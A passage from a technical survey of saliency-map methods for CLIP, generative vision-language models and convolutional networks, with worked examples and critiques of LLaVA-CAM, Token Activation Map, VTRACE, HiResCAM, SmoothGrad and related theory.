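where $s^{\text{dog}}$ is the probability of "dog". The factor in front only changes the overall brightness, which disappears when one rescales the map for display. What remains is the difference between the two gradients, so fur and four legs largely drop out and the map shows what favours "dog" over "cat". For the same photograph, the answer will change if the alternative is "wolf".

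The CLIP-ES paper also compared two ways of summarising the image before computing the similarity. According to Wall and colleagues, averaging the patch tokens gave more complete object regions than using the class token, which gave sharper but patchier maps. That is a good reason to average when segmenting images. But if a CLIP model uses its class token, the averaged map describes a score the model doesn't normally produce.

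LeGrad drops the attention weights altogether. In the form given by Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, it averages the gradients of the similarity score $S_c$ for text $c$ over all heads and layers:

$$V_c = \frac{1}{HL}\sum_{l,h}\nabla_{A^{(l,h)}}S_c$$

The chain rule above implies that a patch scores highly in LeGrad if its value vectors point in a direction that would raise the similarity, however little attention the patch received. LeGrad shows where more attention would have increased the similarity, while the method of Chefer and colleagues shows where the model's actual attention increased it. The two maps could reasonably differ on a photograph where a small dog in a corner received little attention.

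All of these maps can highlight a dog when the text is "cat", and Bilgiç and colleagues trace this to the text vectors. They computed the cosine similarity for all 499,500 pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and the mean was 0.59. No pair was at zero. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the vectors for "dog" and "cat" and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

$$a_B = \cos\theta\; a_A + a_{B\perp A}$$

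where $a_{B\perp A}$ is the part of "cat" that has nothing in common with "dog". For any map that depends linearly on the text vector, the "cat" map is then $\cos\theta$ times the "dog" map plus a remainder. At a cosine of 0.6, more than half of the dog map carries over. The paper treats all the methods it covers as linear, which is too generous: the method of Chefer and colleagues clips negative values and multiplies layers together, so for that method the argument holds only as an approximation. The remainder could also cancel part of what carries over.

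Bilgiç and colleagues call such maps hallucinated explanations. I think this term conflates misrepresenting the model's score with misleading the viewer. CLIP gives a photograph of a dog some similarity to the word "cat", and that similarity probably comes from the dog. A map that highlights the dog may therefore be faithful to the score and mislead only a viewer who takes it to mean that CLIP detected a cat there. Before computing the map, Bilgiç and colleagues remove from the text vector everything it shares with a list of distracting concepts, and they report improvements across three models and five saliency methods. The new map explains the photograph's similarity to the edited text vector, not the similarity CLIP used to rank its answers.

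## Saliency maps for generated answers

CLIP produces a single similarity score, but a generated answer has a score for every token, so a map of the whole answer needs a rule for combining them. In *From Redundancy to Relevance*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024) used the simplest rule, adding the scores. Their method, LLaVA-CAM, applies Grad-CAM inside LLaVA's language model and averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. They wanted to find out in which layers the image influences the answer, a more demanding use of a heatmap than marking a region.

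### LLaVA-CAM step by step

The method starts from the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the answer's tokens and takes their sum:

$$z_{\text{answer}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

If the answer is "The hydrant is red", the words "The" and "is" count as much as "red". The next step differentiates this sum with respect to the activations of one layer of the language model. Zhang and colleagues take the normalised tokens just before the layer's MLP, because the heatmaps looked clearest there. The rest follows the Grad-CAM recipe, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each channel $k$ and a score for each image token. The method repeats this for $N$ noisy copies of the image and takes the mean:

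$$\text{map}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^{(n)} A_k^{(n)}(p)\right)$$

Here $A_k^{(n)}(p)$ is channel $k$ of the image token at grid position $p$ for the $n$-th noisy copy. The last step divides the map by its maximum, colours it and lays it over the photograph. Zhang and colleagues name Smooth Grad-CAM++ as their inspiration, but their formulas contain none of its second and third derivatives, so LLaVA-CAM is ordinary Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad's averaging.

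Because $z_{\text{answer}}$ is a sum of raw logits, it goes up when every logit in the vocabulary rises by the same amount, even though the probabilities don't change. A region that raised the scores of "red", "yellow" and every other word equally would appear bright on the map without making "red" any more likely. CLIP-ES avoids this by differentiating a softmax, and LLaVA-CAM could have done the same.

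The image comes before the question in LLaVA-1.5, so anything specific to the question can enter the map only through the channel weights.

### The cliff layer and the truncation test

For ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the maps focused on the relevant part of a diagram in the early layers and scattered in the later ones. For a question about which organism in a food web contains matter that was once part of the lichen, the early maps highlighted the mushroom. The maps stayed on the right place for more layers in two easier tasks, TextVQA, which involves reading text in a photograph, and POPE, which involves judging whether a given object is present.

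Zhang and colleagues call the point where the image stops contributing the "cliff layer". In LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, they place it at layer 12 for ScienceQA, layer 18 for TextVQA and about layer 30 for captioning. They report both layer 22 and layer 24 for POPE.

To test this, they removed all image tokens from the cliff layer onward and measured accuracy again. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the removal.

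| Model | POPE | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.70 → 85.51 | 65.00 → 66.48 | 59.34 → 60.02 |
| Qwen-VL | 80.81 → 81.13 | 67.12 → 67.67 | 60.60 → 60.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 84.85 → 85.44 | 60.50 → 60.50 | 50.10 → 50.62 |
| Shikra | 75.41 → 76.34 | 45.80 → 46.70 | not reported |
| Intern-VL | 94.01 → 94.58 | 66.20 → 66.85 | 57.00 → 58.18 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | not reported | 70.11 → 70.74 | 64.9 → 65.23 |

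This is good evidence that the models can do without their image tokens in the late layers, because it comes from an intervention. The small gains deserve less weight. None of the 16 results got worse, which is what one would expect if the truncation layer had been chosen using accuracy on the same questions. The paper does describe cliff layers as those where truncation no longer affects accuracy, and it marks them on the accuracy curves.

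The test also does not confirm the heatmaps, because it removes all 576 image tokens at once and so cannot show whether the mushroom mattered more than the rest of the diagram. Attention knockout studies can be more selective because they block the links between chosen tokens in chosen layers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cliff comes early for ScienceQA because hard questions need more layers for reasoning. Another possible explanation is that many of the questions can be answered without the image. Their appendix reports that LLaVA reached 47.5 per cent accuracy when it received no image tokens, and gives a question about the capital of Nebraska as an example that needs no picture. (The appendix does not name the benchmark, but its examples are multiple-choice school questions.) If a benchmark contains many such questions, the image tokens will become dispensable early, regardless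 of how much reasoning follows.

They also acknowledge that they tested only models of about 7 billion parameters and that LLaVA-CAM may not fully capture how the text interacts with the image or how the model reasons. They suggest that layer 32 is a "retrospective" layer, in which the model looks back at the image before answering, but they call this idea speculative and unverified. They proposed it because attention to the image rises again in that layer and because the LLaVA-CAM map there shows many contributing features. The second reason has a mathematical problem.

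### What a map of the last layer can mean

After the last attention step, each token passes through the MLP, a final normalisation and the output matrix by itself. Write $h_p$ for the vector at position $p$ that enters the output matrix, and $w_v$ for the row of that matrix that belongs to the word $v$. The model predicts the next word at a text position $t$, which is the end of the prompt for the first word of the answer and the latest answer token after that. The logit of $v$ and its gradients are

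$$z_v = w_v \cdot h_t, \qquad \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial h_t} = w_v, \qquad \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial h_p} = 0 \ \text{ for } p \neq t$$

Image tokens are among the positions with a gradient of zero. Their gradient is also zero slightly earlier in the layer, where LLaVA-CAM takes its activations, because that point also comes after the attention step. Averaging the gradients over the image tokens would therefore produce a blank map at layer 32.

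Yet Zhang and colleagues show visible maps for layer 32. Their formulas don't specify which positions the average covers, but the weights for these maps must have come from text positions, unless the sum included logits computed at image positions, which are not part of the answer. Ji, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend LLaVA-CAM in *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis and Multi-Round Dialogue* and state that they average the gradients over the whole sequence, including the text.

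With that average over a sequence of $N$ tokens, the weights and the map become

$$\alpha = \frac{w_v}{N}, \qquad \text{map}(p) = \text{ReLU}(\alpha \cdot h_p) = \frac{1}{N}\,\text{ReLU}(w_v \cdot h_p)$$

Apart from the factor $1/N$, this is CAM with a ReLU: the output weights of the chosen word applied to the image features of the last layer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, use this map as their starting point, and the supplement to *Token Activation Map* notes that Grad-CAM and CAM coincide here. (The match is exact only for the vectors that enter the output matrix. At LLaVA-CAM's point in the layer, the gradient has also passed back through the final normalisation and the MLP.)

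This map uses CAM's formula, but CAM's justification does not apply here. Zhou and colleagues designed CAM for networks in which the scores of all locations add up to the logit, whereas here the logit depends on $h_t$ alone. The product $w_v \cdot h_p$ is the logit the model would give "red" if it predicted the next word right after image patch $p$, and nothing in the model uses that prediction. As with the class-token gradients in Vision Transformers, replacing the vectors $h_p$ with random numbers would not change the answer.

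*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that image tokens gradually come to resemble interpretable word vectors as they pass through the layers, which partly explains why such maps often look sensible. A last-layer map for "red" marks the patches whose vectors point in the direction of "red". It therefore gives some information about what the image tokens contain, but doesn't show whether the model used them to produce the answer.

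The practice has spread anyway. The surgical benchmark *SurgXBench* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to single answer tokens at the decoder's last layer. If it uses that layer's output and takes gradients at image positions, the map should be blank. *SurgXBench* sensibly treats the result only as a "soft interpretability measure".

### Why a map fades

Gradients at image positions in middle layers are usually nonzero, because later layers can still read from those positions. A gradient there measures only what the image tokens contribute from that layer on. Suppose an image token holds a number $v$, the first layer copies half of it to the answer's position, and no later layer reads the image again. The output is $0.5v$. Its gradient with respect to the image token is 0.5 before the first layer and zero after it, although the answer depends only on the image.

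So when image influence fades, the text positions have already received information from the image tokens, and the fading does not mean that the model ignored the picture. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* supports this interpretation. In object identification tasks, it found that some information moved from the image tokens to the last token position in the middle to late layers. Zhang and colleagues blur the distinction when they write that image tokens "do not impact the answers" in middle or deep layers. That may be true of the tokens in those layers, but the information they carried earlier can still determine the answer.

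LLaVA-CAM's colours can't show the image's influence fading, because the method divides every map by its own maximum. The brightest spot is therefore just as bright in a layer where the image hardly matters as in one where it matters a great deal. In the deep layers, viewers see the pattern change from concentrated to scattered. Showing that the influence had become smaller would require the gradients before rescaling, or a truncation test.

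Ji and colleagues use these maps to support a stronger claim. They asked LLaVA models whether the main figure in a photograph was a nurse. For women, the map tended to highlight clothing, posture and background, and for men, the face and other signs of gender. They recognised that the maps alone were weak evidence, so they kept only the image tokens that scored high on the map and asked the model the person's gender. From the replies they derived a second score, which is higher when the kept tokens reveal less about gender. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they compared men and women in the 12 occupations where accuracy differed most between them. In all 12, the group whose occupation the model recognised more accurately also had the higher second score.

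This regularity makes the maps more interesting than a few chosen photographs would. But the follow-up question only tests what the kept tokens contain. A token can encode a person's gender even when the model answers "nurse" because of the uniform encoded in the same token.

### One word at a time

One can make a separate map for each word instead of adding up all the logits. The logits for "The" and "is" then don't affect the maps for other words, but the user is left with a dozen maps. Some methods first select the visually relevant words, as *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) does.

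Li and colleagues ran into another difficulty. When the model Qwen2-VL-2B captioned a photograph of a laid table, the map for "fork" also lit up the plate, which the caption had mentioned just before. They blame interference from earlier words, and their method, Token Activation Map, tries to subtract it. Let $A_i$ be the CAM of word $i$, and let $E_i$ be a weighted average of the maps of all earlier words, in which words more closely related to word $i$ count for more. (Repetitions of the same word get a weight of zero, so that a second "fork" does not erase itself.) The corrected map is

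$$\bar{A}_i = \text{ReLU}\big(D(A_i - sE_i)\big), \qquad s = \frac{A_i \cdot E_i}{E_i \cdot E_i}$$

The least-squares factor $s$ makes $A_i - sE_i$ as small as possible. The filter $D$ removes isolated bright specks. It sorts the values in each 3 by 3 window and takes a weighted average, with the most weight on values near the median.

In an example with two patches, one on the fork and one on the plate, the map for "fork" is (3, 2) and the map of the earlier words is (0, 4). Then $s = 8/16 = 0.5$, and subtracting $s$ times the second map from the first gives (3, 0), which reduces the plate patch's value to zero.

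This diagnosis is doubtful, however, because the words of the answer come after the image and cannot change its features. The uncorrected map for "fork" would have highlighted the plate even if the caption had never mentioned one. The overlap more likely comes from the output weights of "fork" and "plate" pointing in similar directions, as the text vectors for "dog" and "cat" do in CLIP, or from patches on the plate that also carry information about the cutlery. Li and colleagues did find that related words have more similar maps, but similar output weights would produce the same pattern. The correlation between relatedness and the distance between maps was −0.16 for random pairs of words and −0.36 for the most closely related pairs.

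The correction can also remove real evidence. In "a red hydrant", the maps for both words should highlight the same patches. If the map for "red" is (0, 4) and the one for "hydrant" is (0, 2), the subtraction leaves nothing for "hydrant". Li and colleagues call the procedure "estimated causal inference", but it never changes an input or an activation to measure the effect. As a check, they replaced the target word's map with that of a random earlier word, and the overlap with the marked object fell to 6.2 per cent, less than a quarter of its former value. This shows that the maps are specific to their words, but not that the subtracted part was irrelevant to the model.

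The method does well on the paper's own measures. The paper compares the maps with outlines of objects that people had drawn, and also checks whether the maps stay dark for function words such as "the" and "and". A score combining the two rose from 30.1 to 39.1 per cent for Qwen2-VL-2B on captions of COCO photographs, and it rose for all seven models tested. A good part of the gain came from keeping the maps dark for function words. On a second dataset, GranDf, the same model's overlap with objects rose only from 17.9 to 18.7 per cent, while its score for function words rose from 62 to 89.

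These are measures of plausibility, as Li and colleagues say. They rejected tests of faithfulness, arguing that masking part of the image makes the model write a different text, which leaves no fixed word whose score can be tracked. The methods at the end of this section avoid this problem by keeping the original answer, feeding it to the model word by word along with the masked image, and recording how probable it still is.

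### Models that write all the words at once

Diffusion language models start with an answer made of blanks and fill in many positions in parallel over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Computing a gradient map therefore requires choosing a step as well as a layer. In *Diffusion-CAM*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) accept only a step in which the layer still contains all the image tokens. For LaViDa, the model they describe in most detail, only the first step qualifies. They trace the summed score of selected answer tokens back to the image tokens of that step and compute an ordinary Grad-CAM map, averaging the gradients over image positions only.

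Four clean-up procedures then smooth out specks, set a threshold for confident regions, dim the background, and subtract activity linked to repeated words such as "a". On COCO photographs, the finished maps overlapped with the marked objects by 30.1 per cent, against 20.0 for LLaVA-CAM and 15.2 for Token Activation Map, which Li and colleagues had designed for left-to-right models. Without the clean-up, Diffusion-CAM scored 20.1, so nearly all of its gain over LLaVA-CAM comes from these procedures. They run after the gradients are computed and do not use the model again, so the better score is no reason to think the map is more faithful. Zuo and colleagues also concede that for abstract words such as "love" or "guilt" the map spreads over the whole scene.

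Their comparison of layers is more informative. It includes a contrast score, which divides the average brightness inside the marked object by the average outside it.

| Layer | LLaVA-CAM overlap | LLaVA-CAM contrast | Diffusion-CAM overlap | Diffusion-CAM contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0% | 2.18 | 30.1% | 2.58 |
| 20 | 13.0% | 1.44 | 29.6% | 1.58 |
| 25 | 16.1% | 1.19 | 22.4% | 1.22 |
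| 29 | 17.2% | 1.00 | 19.1% | 1.03 |

By layer 29 the maps are no brighter on the object than off it, which is consistent with the idea that the model has little left to extract from the image tokens by then. This also shows a weakness in the overlap score, because LLaVA-CAM's overlap rises between layers 20 and 29 while its contrast falls to 1. A map that is no brighter on the object can score 17 per cent, so the 20 per cent that LLaVA-CAM reaches at its best layer is not a strong result.

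### Maps for whole answers

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, returns to a single map for the whole answer, but doesn't let every word count equally. The method builds on the path-following rule of Chefer and colleagues, so it tracks what each generated token could have taken from the image, and does not depend on what the image tokens look like in the last layer. Attention heads that concentrate on positions with positive gradients get more weight, and so do later layers. The final map is a weighted sum of the maps $R_t$ of the individual tokens:

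$$\text{map} = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, and $a_t$ is the token's average relevance to the words of the prompt.

In one of Shen's examples, the model listed rice, vegetables and noodles for a photograph of several dishes, although there were no noodles. The map for "noodles" still highlighted a region of the photograph. The model had given "noodles" a low probability $p_t$, so the word hardly affected the combined map. Shen counts this as a strength, but it also plays down the mistake, so the map for the single word is more useful for finding out why the model listed noodles.

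Shen keeps function words in the combined map because, he argues, they carry "decisive importance" for what the model writes next and often have clean, meaningful maps of their own. Li and colleagues' Token Activation Map, by contrast, scores better when the maps for these words are dark. These two views of the model can't both be right, and measuring how much the maps overlap with objects won't show which one is.

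Shen tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters. Its heatmaps had a rank correlation of 0.250 with heatmaps that people had made for the same questions. The correlation was 0.020 for Grad-CAM at the final layer and −0.153 for the method of Chefer and colleagues, or 0.171 when that method was restricted to the last 12 layers. The low correlation for Grad-CAM is hardly surprising, given the limits on what a final-layer map can mean.

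Without the extra weight on late layers, GLIMPSE's correlation dropped from 0.250 to −0.167. The setting Shen chose gives each layer an initial weight about 22 per cent greater than that of the layer before, so a layer 20 steps earlier starts with roughly one fifty-fifth of the weight. Shen reports the settings that performed best, so agreement with people partly shaped the method.

He also removed the top-ranked patches and measured how the model's confidence in its original answer fell. He then restored patches to a blurred image and measured how that confidence recovered. The scores below cover the first 30 per cent of patches.

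| Map | Removal (lower is better) | Restoration (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, final layer | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last 12 layers | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Heatmaps made by people | 0.589 | 0.502 |

Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that people who knew nothing about the model's activations ranked the patches better than the best method with full access to those activations. Evidently the model depends largely on the regions people look at, and GLIMPSE still misses some of what matters.

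### Tracing an answer back through written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so information from the image can reach the answer through those words. For example, given a photograph, a model might write that the person is wearing a cap with a badge, then conclude that the person is a police officer. The answer may draw mostly on the words "cap" and "badge", in which case a method that measures only direct links from image to answer will give the cap in the photograph a low score.

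Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, describe such a case involving an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to second.

Their method, VTRACE, first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one, by checking how well what the later token takes from it lines up with the later token's total update. The results fill a matrix $W$, which the method rescales so that its largest entry is about 1. Multiplying $W$ by itself gives the contributions over two steps, a third factor gives those over three, and so on. VTRACE adds them all up, with a factor $\gamma$ that sets how much longer paths count:

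$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

The sum has a finite number of terms because tokens contribute only to later tokens, so every path must end. Small links can add up along these paths. For example, if $\gamma = 1$, a patch might contribute 0.05 directly to the answer and 0.3 to each of five reasoning words, each of which contributes 0.2 to the answer. The indirect paths then add 5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.3, six times the direct contribution.

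The scoring rule calls for caution because it gives patches at the bottom of the photograph more chances to collect a high score than patches at the top. It multiplies what a token passes on by one plus what it has received from earlier tokens. Patches can also receive from earlier patches, and a patch at the bottom has many more predecessors than one at the top.

VTRACE also corrects the balance between image and text. Yuan and colleagues noticed that existing methods put option letters, punctuation and question words at the top of their rankings and left almost no room for the image. To fix the proportions, they mask the image tokens, the text tokens, and then both, and measure how far the log-probability of the model's response drops each time. If the drops are 2, 5 and 9, the image's share of the joint effect is

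$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 9 - 5) = 3, \qquad \phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 9 - 2) = 6$$

and the method rescales the image scores until they hold one third of the total. This is a real intervention, but it only settles how much the image mattered as a whole. The ranking of patches within the image stays as it was.

On six benchmarks with the model Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE outperformed seven other methods. When Yuan and colleagues ranked only image patches, VTRACE improved the insertion score by 6.8 per cent on average and the deletion score by 9.3 per cent. When they ranked image and text together, the improvements were 7.1 and 18.0 per cent. Tracing paths through intermediate tokens accounted for most of the difference. Without it, the insertion score for image patches fell from 0.631 to 0.578, and the joint score fell from 0.610 to 0.470. The comparison did not include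 GLIMPSE or LLaVA-CAM, the other methods in this section.

VTRACE also beat the best competitor when the model's answer was wrong, which is when people most want an explanation. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues used VTRACE's scores to decide which tokens should receive credit during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller model, averaged 65.27 per cent accuracy over eight benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 63.99 per cent with ordinary training. The insertion and deletion scores are better evidence that VTRACE accurately describes how the model works, because a training signal can be useful without being accurate.

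Those scores measure the likelihood of the entire response, most of which is reasoning. A patch can rank highly because the model needed it to write a sentence about a badge, even if the final answer would have been the same without that sentence. VTRACE can also attribute a single answer token, but the main evaluation attributes the entire response.

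## What mathematics says a saliency map can guarantee

Insertion and deletion scores measure how well a map did on one test set, while a proof covers every image if the network meets its conditions. CAM came with a proof that, on the networks it was designed for, the scores of all locations add up to the logit. Grad-CAM extended the method to other networks, but the proof does not cover them.

### How averaging can reverse the evidence

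Take a single feature map on a 2 by 2 grid, together with the gradient of the logit in each cell:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

The four gradients average 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by 1 and marks the top-left cell with +4. But that cell's own gradient is −1, so its gradient times its activation is −4. The average is positive only because of the gradients in the other three cells, where the activation is zero.

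Suppose a single linear layer computes the logit from these cells, so the gradients are its weights. Ignoring the bias, the logit is −1 × 4 = −4, and setting the top-left activation to zero would raise it to 0. Grad-CAM therefore shows the top-left cell as the only evidence for the class, when it is the only evidence against it.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this fault to the averaging step. A single weight per feature map can brighten the whole map, dim it or flip all its signs, but it can't change the sign of one cell. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

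$$M(p)=\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k(p)}\,A^k(p)$$

In the example, HiResCAM assigns −4 to the top-left cell. The usual ReLU then leaves a blank map, which is correct because no cell raised the class score.

The proof covers convolutional networks that end in one fully connected layer, with HiResCAM applied at the last convolutional layer. In this case, $M(p)$ is exactly the amount location $p$ adds to the logit. Setting that location's activations to zero lowers the logit by $M(p)$, so the map supports a causal claim. As with CAM, the guarantee covers grid cells, not the pixels beneath them.

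CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map on networks of the CAM type. Standard ResNets and DenseNets are of this type, so Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm at their last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin had to build variants of both architectures without global average pooling to make the methods differ. On PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but only because its own map was used as the true contributions.

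They also showed pairs of maps to 42 crowd workers, who gave 3,750 judgments. For most classes, the Grad-CAM maps looked more plausible despite being less accurate, and workers more often rated their highlights as bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object than HiResCAM's. For sofas, workers judged Grad-CAM more focused 80 per cent of the time and HiResCAM 13 per cent of the time.

Draelos and Carin show two lung findings on CT scans for which Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) attributes such misleading maps to Grad-CAM's lack of a guarantee about location.

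### Why the guarantee does not carry over to transformers

People now use HiResCAM on transformers too. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to the normalised tokens at the start of the last block of DINOv2, an image encoder. The proof does not apply here because an attention step and an MLP lie between those tokens and the classifier.

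Multiplying activations by gradients gives contributions that don't add up to the score when later layers multiply activations with one another, as attention does with its weights and values. For example, if a score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, it equals 6. Each activation's gradient is the other's value, so HiResCAM assigns each a contribution of 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 12. The cross-attention maps that many papers take from ALBEF use the same entry-by-entry product, and they also lack a proof that the contributions add up to the score.

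Computing the map at the very end of the network doesn't help. In a generative model such as LLaVA, the vectors that enter the output matrix meet the linear condition, but the image tokens have zero gradients there, so HiResCAM would correctly give each of them a score of zero.

Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that could guarantee, for every convolutional network and every layer, a map of the locations the network used for a specific class. They recommend choosing a network for which a guarantee exists when the explanation has to be trustworthy. That is sensible for someone building a medical classifier, but it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing vision-language model.

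### SmoothGrad describes a smoothed model

Smilkov and colleagues offered only a conjecture about why averaging over noisy copies improves a gradient map, and they called for theoretical arguments. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, supplied an exact identity. With $\varepsilon$ for the random noise and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over infinitely many copies,

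$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla \bar f(x),\qquad \bar f(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The identity holds because averaging and differentiation can be done in either order, which makes SmoothGrad the exact gradient of $\bar f$. The function $\bar f$ is a different model from $f$, and its score for an image is the average of the scores that $f$ gives to noisy copies of that image. SmoothGrad therefore describes $f$ only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

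A one-pixel example shows how much a model and its smoothed version can differ. Let $f(x)=\max(0,\,x-0.1)$ and take $x=0$. The output and gradient are both 0, since small changes in $x$ have no effect. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 16 per cent of the noisy copies land above 0.1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. With noise of 0.2, the share is about 31 per cent and SmoothGrad gives about 0.31. The smoothed model's output at $x=0$, which is the average of $f$ over the noisy copies, is about 0.008 with the lower noise and 0.04 with the higher.

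These numbers are all correct. The plain gradient shows that a tiny change in $x$ does nothing, but not that raising $x$ to 0.5 would change the output. The slope further away does contribute to SmoothGrad, and how much depends on the noise level. A SmoothGrad map published without its noise level is therefore incomplete, because the reader cannot tell which smoothed model it describes.

More noise makes the map more stable. Wang and colleagues prove that if the model's score never exceeds $F$ in size, the smoothed gradient can change by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of change in the image, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ cuts this limit to a quarter. They also tested tiny image changes designed to alter the map but not the predicted class. Smoothed maps were more robust to these changes than plain gradients on most measures.

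But a stable map isn't necessarily faithful. With enough noise, the limit on how much the signed map can change between images approaches zero, so the map hardly depends on the image. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between stability and fidelity. It also proves a limit, proportional to $1/\sigma$, on how much the map can change when the network's weights change.

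*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives another way to read the signed average. It proves that SmoothGrad has the same closed form as C-LIME, a method that scores noisy copies of an image and fits a linear model to the results. A pixel's SmoothGrad value is therefore its slope in the best linear fit to the model's behaviour around the image. One could in principle estimate this slope from the model's scores alone, without gradients, but that would take a huge number of copies because one pixel's effect is tiny compared with the combined effect of noise in all the others.

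Real maps average a finite number of copies. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) analyses how fast such averages converge. The random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ copies, so halving it takes four times as many. About 14 per cent of the variation between single maps remains with 50 copies, and about 45 per cent with the five that Omeiza and colleagues used for Smooth Grad-CAM++. For gradient methods, the guaranteed accuracy also depends on the size of the network's weights, so no fixed number of copies is enough for every network.

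Averaging more copies also can't fix the problem that noise pushes some pixel values out of range. A pure white pixel is already at its maximum, so half of the noisy copies make it brighter than white, and the smoothed model includes the network's responses to these impossible images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports probabilities as high as 12.62 per cent that noise pushes a value out of range.

### Clipping before averaging

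The identity requires averaging signed gradients. If a map's value at one location flips between +3 and −3 from copy to copy, the signed average is 0. Applying a ReLU to each copy before averaging gives 1.5, and taking absolute values first gives 3. Taking the absolute value after averaging removes only the sign of the correct result.

LLaVA-CAM applies the ReLU to each noisy copy's map before averaging, which creates an upward bias that extra copies cannot remove. If a value is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, its clipped average approaches about $0.4s$ rather than zero. Part of a bright region may therefore reflect only the map's instability there. Ji and colleagues similarly apply a ReLU to each layer's map before combining layers, so evidence against an answer in one layer cannot offset evidence for it in another.

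Moving LLaVA-CAM's ReLU outside the average would remove the bias, but the map still wouldn't be the gradient of a smoothed model. The identity applies to gradients with respect to the image, while LLaVA-CAM averages products of gradients and internal activations, both of which change with the noise.

### Noise that moves the map

Averaging works best when noise makes each location's value vary around a fixed level. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* that noise also moves the highlights to other places. In a convolutional network with max-pooling, the gradient passes back only through the largest activation in each small window. If noise makes a neighbouring activation the largest, the gradient moves to that neighbour.

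For transformers, the argument starts from the attention matrix, which is a factor in the gradient. Noise in the image changes the attention weights, which shifts the gradient to other tokens. To explain why this shift could be large, Essafouri and colleagues use an idealised model in which tokens behave like particles that gather into clusters, and small initial differences can change which cluster a particle joins. They also cite a proof that no single constant limits how much attention's output can change relative to the change in its input.

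I find the mechanism plausible, but this is not a theorem about displaced maps, and Essafouri and colleagues call their analysis "diagnostic rather than formal". The missing constant is also weaker support than it seems, because it is missing only when inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the particle model, tokens lie on a sphere, which is bounded, so a constant does exist, although it may be too large to be useful.

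The mechanism could operate in any network with max-pooling or attention, including vision-language models. Essafouri and colleagues tested it on only one network, a weather model over France that combines convolution and attention. They explained its rainfall forecasts for Paris by mapping the gradient with respect to high-altitude wind. At noise levels that worsened the forecast by less than 1 per cent, the centre of the map moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, or four to six grid points on a grid of 512 by 640. When the model's own forecasts were fed back in to predict five hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 kilometres. Measured in pixels on a photograph, the first shift would usually stay within one patch, but the second would extend beyond it.

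The proposed remedy, WassersteinGrad, replaces the ordinary average with the map that the noisy maps could turn into with the least total movement. If three maps have their peaks at positions 4, 5 and 6, an ordinary average spreads the highlight over all three, while WassersteinGrad places it at 5. This is reasonable for a storm system whose position is slightly uncertain. But if half of the maps highlight a dog at position 2 and the other half a cat at position 8, it also places the highlight at 5, between the animals. WassersteinGrad also made no clear difference to faithfulness in the five-hour forecasts, where it scored 0.762 against 0.757 for SmoothGrad, with standard errors of about 0.016.

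### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The problems so far come from particular steps, such as averaging gradients or clipping too early. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a limit for all methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

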